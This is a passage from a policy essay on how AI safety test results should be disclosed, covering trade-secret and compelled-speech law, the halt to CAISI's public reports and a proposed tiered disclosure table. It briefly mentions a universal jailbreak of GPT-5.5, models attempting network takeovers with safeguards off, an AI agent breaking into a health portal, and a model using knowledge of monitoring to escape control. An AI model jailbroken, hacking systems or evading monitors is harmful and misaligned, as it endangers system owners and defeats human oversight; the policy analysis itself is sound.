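An AI reporting law can therefore avoid many of these claims by stating, before any report is due, what officials may publish. If California published the internal-use summaries it now promises to keep confidential, developers would have a much better case.

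Later decisions have limited how much a government can demand in return for permission to sell. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling produce in ordinary commerce was not a special government benefit. An AI developer could say the same about releasing a model. The argument would be strong against a law that required the developer to publish its training methods but weak against one that required only a confidential report, because confidentiality would preserve most of the trade secrets' value.

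Elon Musk's company xAI made this kind of argument in December 2025, when it sued to stop a California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

### Compelled speech

xAI also argued that the law violated its right to free speech, which includes a right not to speak. American courts usually let a government require companies to state plain facts about what they sell, under a standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). They are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a contested subject.

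In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against parts of two California laws. One law required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take a position on controversial questions.

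The other law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the state attorney general on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found this requirement probably unconstitutional too, even though the law kept the assessments confidential. A reporting requirement may therefore be unconstitutional even if the reports go only to an official and are not published.

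In November 2025 the court temporarily blocked one climate law's requirement that large companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but let another law's requirement to publish emissions figures go ahead. Judges may be more comfortable with figures than with assessments, although a temporary order is weak evidence of this.

On this reasoning, a duty to report that a model completed a simulated attack in eight of ten attempts, with a stated token budget, looks fairly safe from legal challenge. SB 53 is more open to challenge because it also requires developers to give judgments about catastrophic risk. But those judgments concern deaths and physical damage, whereas the 2024 cases concerned lawful speech. A duty to assess a model's political bias would be closer to what the Ninth Circuit rejected.

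Confidential reports have a legal advantage over compulsory publication because the company does not have to deliver a message to its own customers. The government can publish its own summary instead. Compulsory testing requires the company to say very little, so a developer would be more likely to challenge it as a taking of trade secrets or an unreasonable search than as compelled speech.

### What outsiders can learn about one model

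GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows why it matters who publishes test results. AISI reported that the model succeeded on 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks, according to Digital Today. It took less than 11 minutes on one task that might take a human expert 12 hours. AISI also reported that the model completed the attack on The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which rose to three in its later results. The model never completed the attack on Cooling Tower.

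Outsiders learned less about whether OpenAI's safeguards would keep that ability from criminals. AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

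A system card is useful because the developer knows things about the model that nobody else does, but the developer also decides which embarrassing results to describe and how. AISI's separate publication gives readers something to compare the card with. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of GPT-5.5. Americans get much of their official information about American models from a British institute. This is another reason the White House's request to hold new models back from AISI mattered.

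AISI also publishes selectively. It began testing in November 2023 but published its first analysis of trends only two years later, and it has released too little about its laboratory studies in biology for outsiders to assess them.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details, which came from unnamed sources. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

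An earlier sign of the change came in May, when, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The halt was partial. CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models in July. On 24 November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people with a task, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the centre had released none of its regular assessments since August.

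CAISI had published little about American models before June. Its public reports since 2025 had been about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. In the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI refer only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them. The public therefore lost less information about American models through the halt than it might seem, because most of it was already secret.

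Fear of helping attackers does not fully explain which results CAISI could still publish. The Kimi K3 assessment reported that a model about to become free to download could take over a small, weakly defended company network, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. The same finding about a closed American model would be less useful to a criminal, because the developer can tighten the filters and ban users. A better security reason, which the administration has not given publicly, is that results for American models might reveal where officials have set their classified threshold.

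Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should handle serious threats to national security, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt to publication. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship, which Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study.

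Publication also lets people check the testers' work. In the spring CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than DeepSeek claimed and that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared the second finding with an independent index that showed the gap staying about the same, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Readers could weigh that criticism because they could see CAISI's results. Nobody outside government can check the tests of Mythos or GPT-5.6 in this way.

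### A secret rulebook

The White House also kept the August testing framework private, and even the companies involved may not have a copy. Officials circulated a draft and the companies sent back changes, but they are now essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Scoop* also reports that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the one at Hugging Face.

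In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues against this secrecy. He accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out an attack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. If these are kept secret, people may suspect that political connections determine which companies win approval. Nolan reported that critics similarly worry that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

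The June order already lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the secrecy does more to keep the criteria from competitors and the public than from the companies most able to exploit them. This weakens one defence officials could offer, that a developer who knows the criteria can train a model to stay just below the threshold.

### What is dangerous to publish

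Some details should stay secret, at least for a while. A transcript of a successful attack may contain code that exploits an unknown flaw in real software, and publishing a jailbreak that still works lets anyone use it. Security researchers deal with this by telling the software's maker first and publishing once there is a fix, which works for closed models but not for open ones.

Test questions are a different case, because publishing them mainly damages the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Max Fenkell of Scale said that models learn widely shared tests too well, so the questions must be new to them. Scale still published the overall results. The best models got about 67% right, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question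 could have a harmful use.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish how a developer trains a model to behave from the safeguards that catch violations. Describing the training generally reveals no specific weakness, but a hacker, or a model trying to escape control, might use a description of the monitoring system to avoid it.

Summary figures are much less dangerous and can help defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a March report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that a model's full attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65 and that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. A company can use these findings to decide whether to spend more on monitoring, while an attacker learns little from them. Publishing the method also helps. Woodward and Rogoyski could point out that Kimi K3's overall hacking score rested on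 a single benchmark, because the two institutes had said so.

### Sharing with allied governments

AISI and CAISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. Kimi K3 was easy to share because it belonged to neither country. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it is unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access to unreleased American models. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

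The argument for sharing with allies is that they face the same attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the export order on Mythos and Fable in June, when businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning. They want these countries to negotiate guarantees of access in advance. The argument against sharing is that each additional government is another possible source of leaks, and a developer that trusted one government with its secrets may not have agreed to share them with others.

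Governments can share test results without sharing the model, which removes much of that risk. American testers could tell Britain that a new model can break into a certain kind of network, and how to defend against it, while the weights stay in California. Intelligence agencies already share information on the condition that the recipient passes it on only with permission. A reporting law could adopt the same rule and list in advance the governments that might receive developers' information. That notice would also weaken any later claim under the *Monsanto* ruling.

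Governments need a faster way to learn about incidents. Australia's government should not have to wait for a company's announcement to learn that an AI agent has broken into one of its health portals. If another government already knows, it can send a short warning without revealing any trade secrets.

### Tiered disclosure

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a short summary and giving regulators or trusted outside experts the sensitive details. Some information could become public after a delay. They warn that a developer that has to publish all its findings immediately may avoid looking too closely. Confidential reviews can make companies more open. They cite METR's recent assessment of the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which each company let METR examine its best internal models.

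The table applies this idea to the hypothetical model due for release on 1 March 2027, which took over a defended network in eight of ten attempts. The division is illustrative, because Charnock and colleagues for now let developers decide what goes in each tier.

| Part of the report | Government tester | Independent verifier | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and launch date | From 1 February | From 1 February | At release |
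| Network attack | Full transcripts, including working attack code | Method, token budget and transcripts with the attack code removed | Success in 8 of 10 attempts (95% interval 49% to 94%), the token budget, and the fact that safeguards were off |
| Safeguards | The jailbreak itself | The type of attack and evidence that the fix works | Six hours of expert work to defeat them, and whether anyone outside the company has checked the fix |
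| Internal use | Tasks, hours without human steering, share of code changes that a person reviews | The same, with company records to check it against | A short description of the main uses and precautions |
| Security of the weights | Serious weaknesses and deadlines for fixing them | Full description of the controls | Whether a verifier has examined them, and its overall finding |
| Decision on release | Full reasons, including any classified ones | Reasons that concern its own findings | Who decided, what they decided and the main reason |

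The verifier sees some information that the government does not, such as the company's internal records. This separation limits what a leak from either one could reveal. No column includes the model weights.

An outside expert could see from the public column that ten attempts are few, or that nobody had confirmed the fix, but could not rerun the test. A second institute or verifier would need the government's version to rerun it, and could then say publicly whether it agreed with the result.

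Any such scheme depends on who decides what to withhold. Developers have an interest in calling embarrassing facts trade secrets, and governments can call them matters of national security. California requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. No comparable law requires CAISI to publish its results, so an instruction from the White House was enough to stop its reports. Congress could require CAISI to publish the facts in the last column within, say, 30 days of a model's release, and to give a reason for anything it left out.
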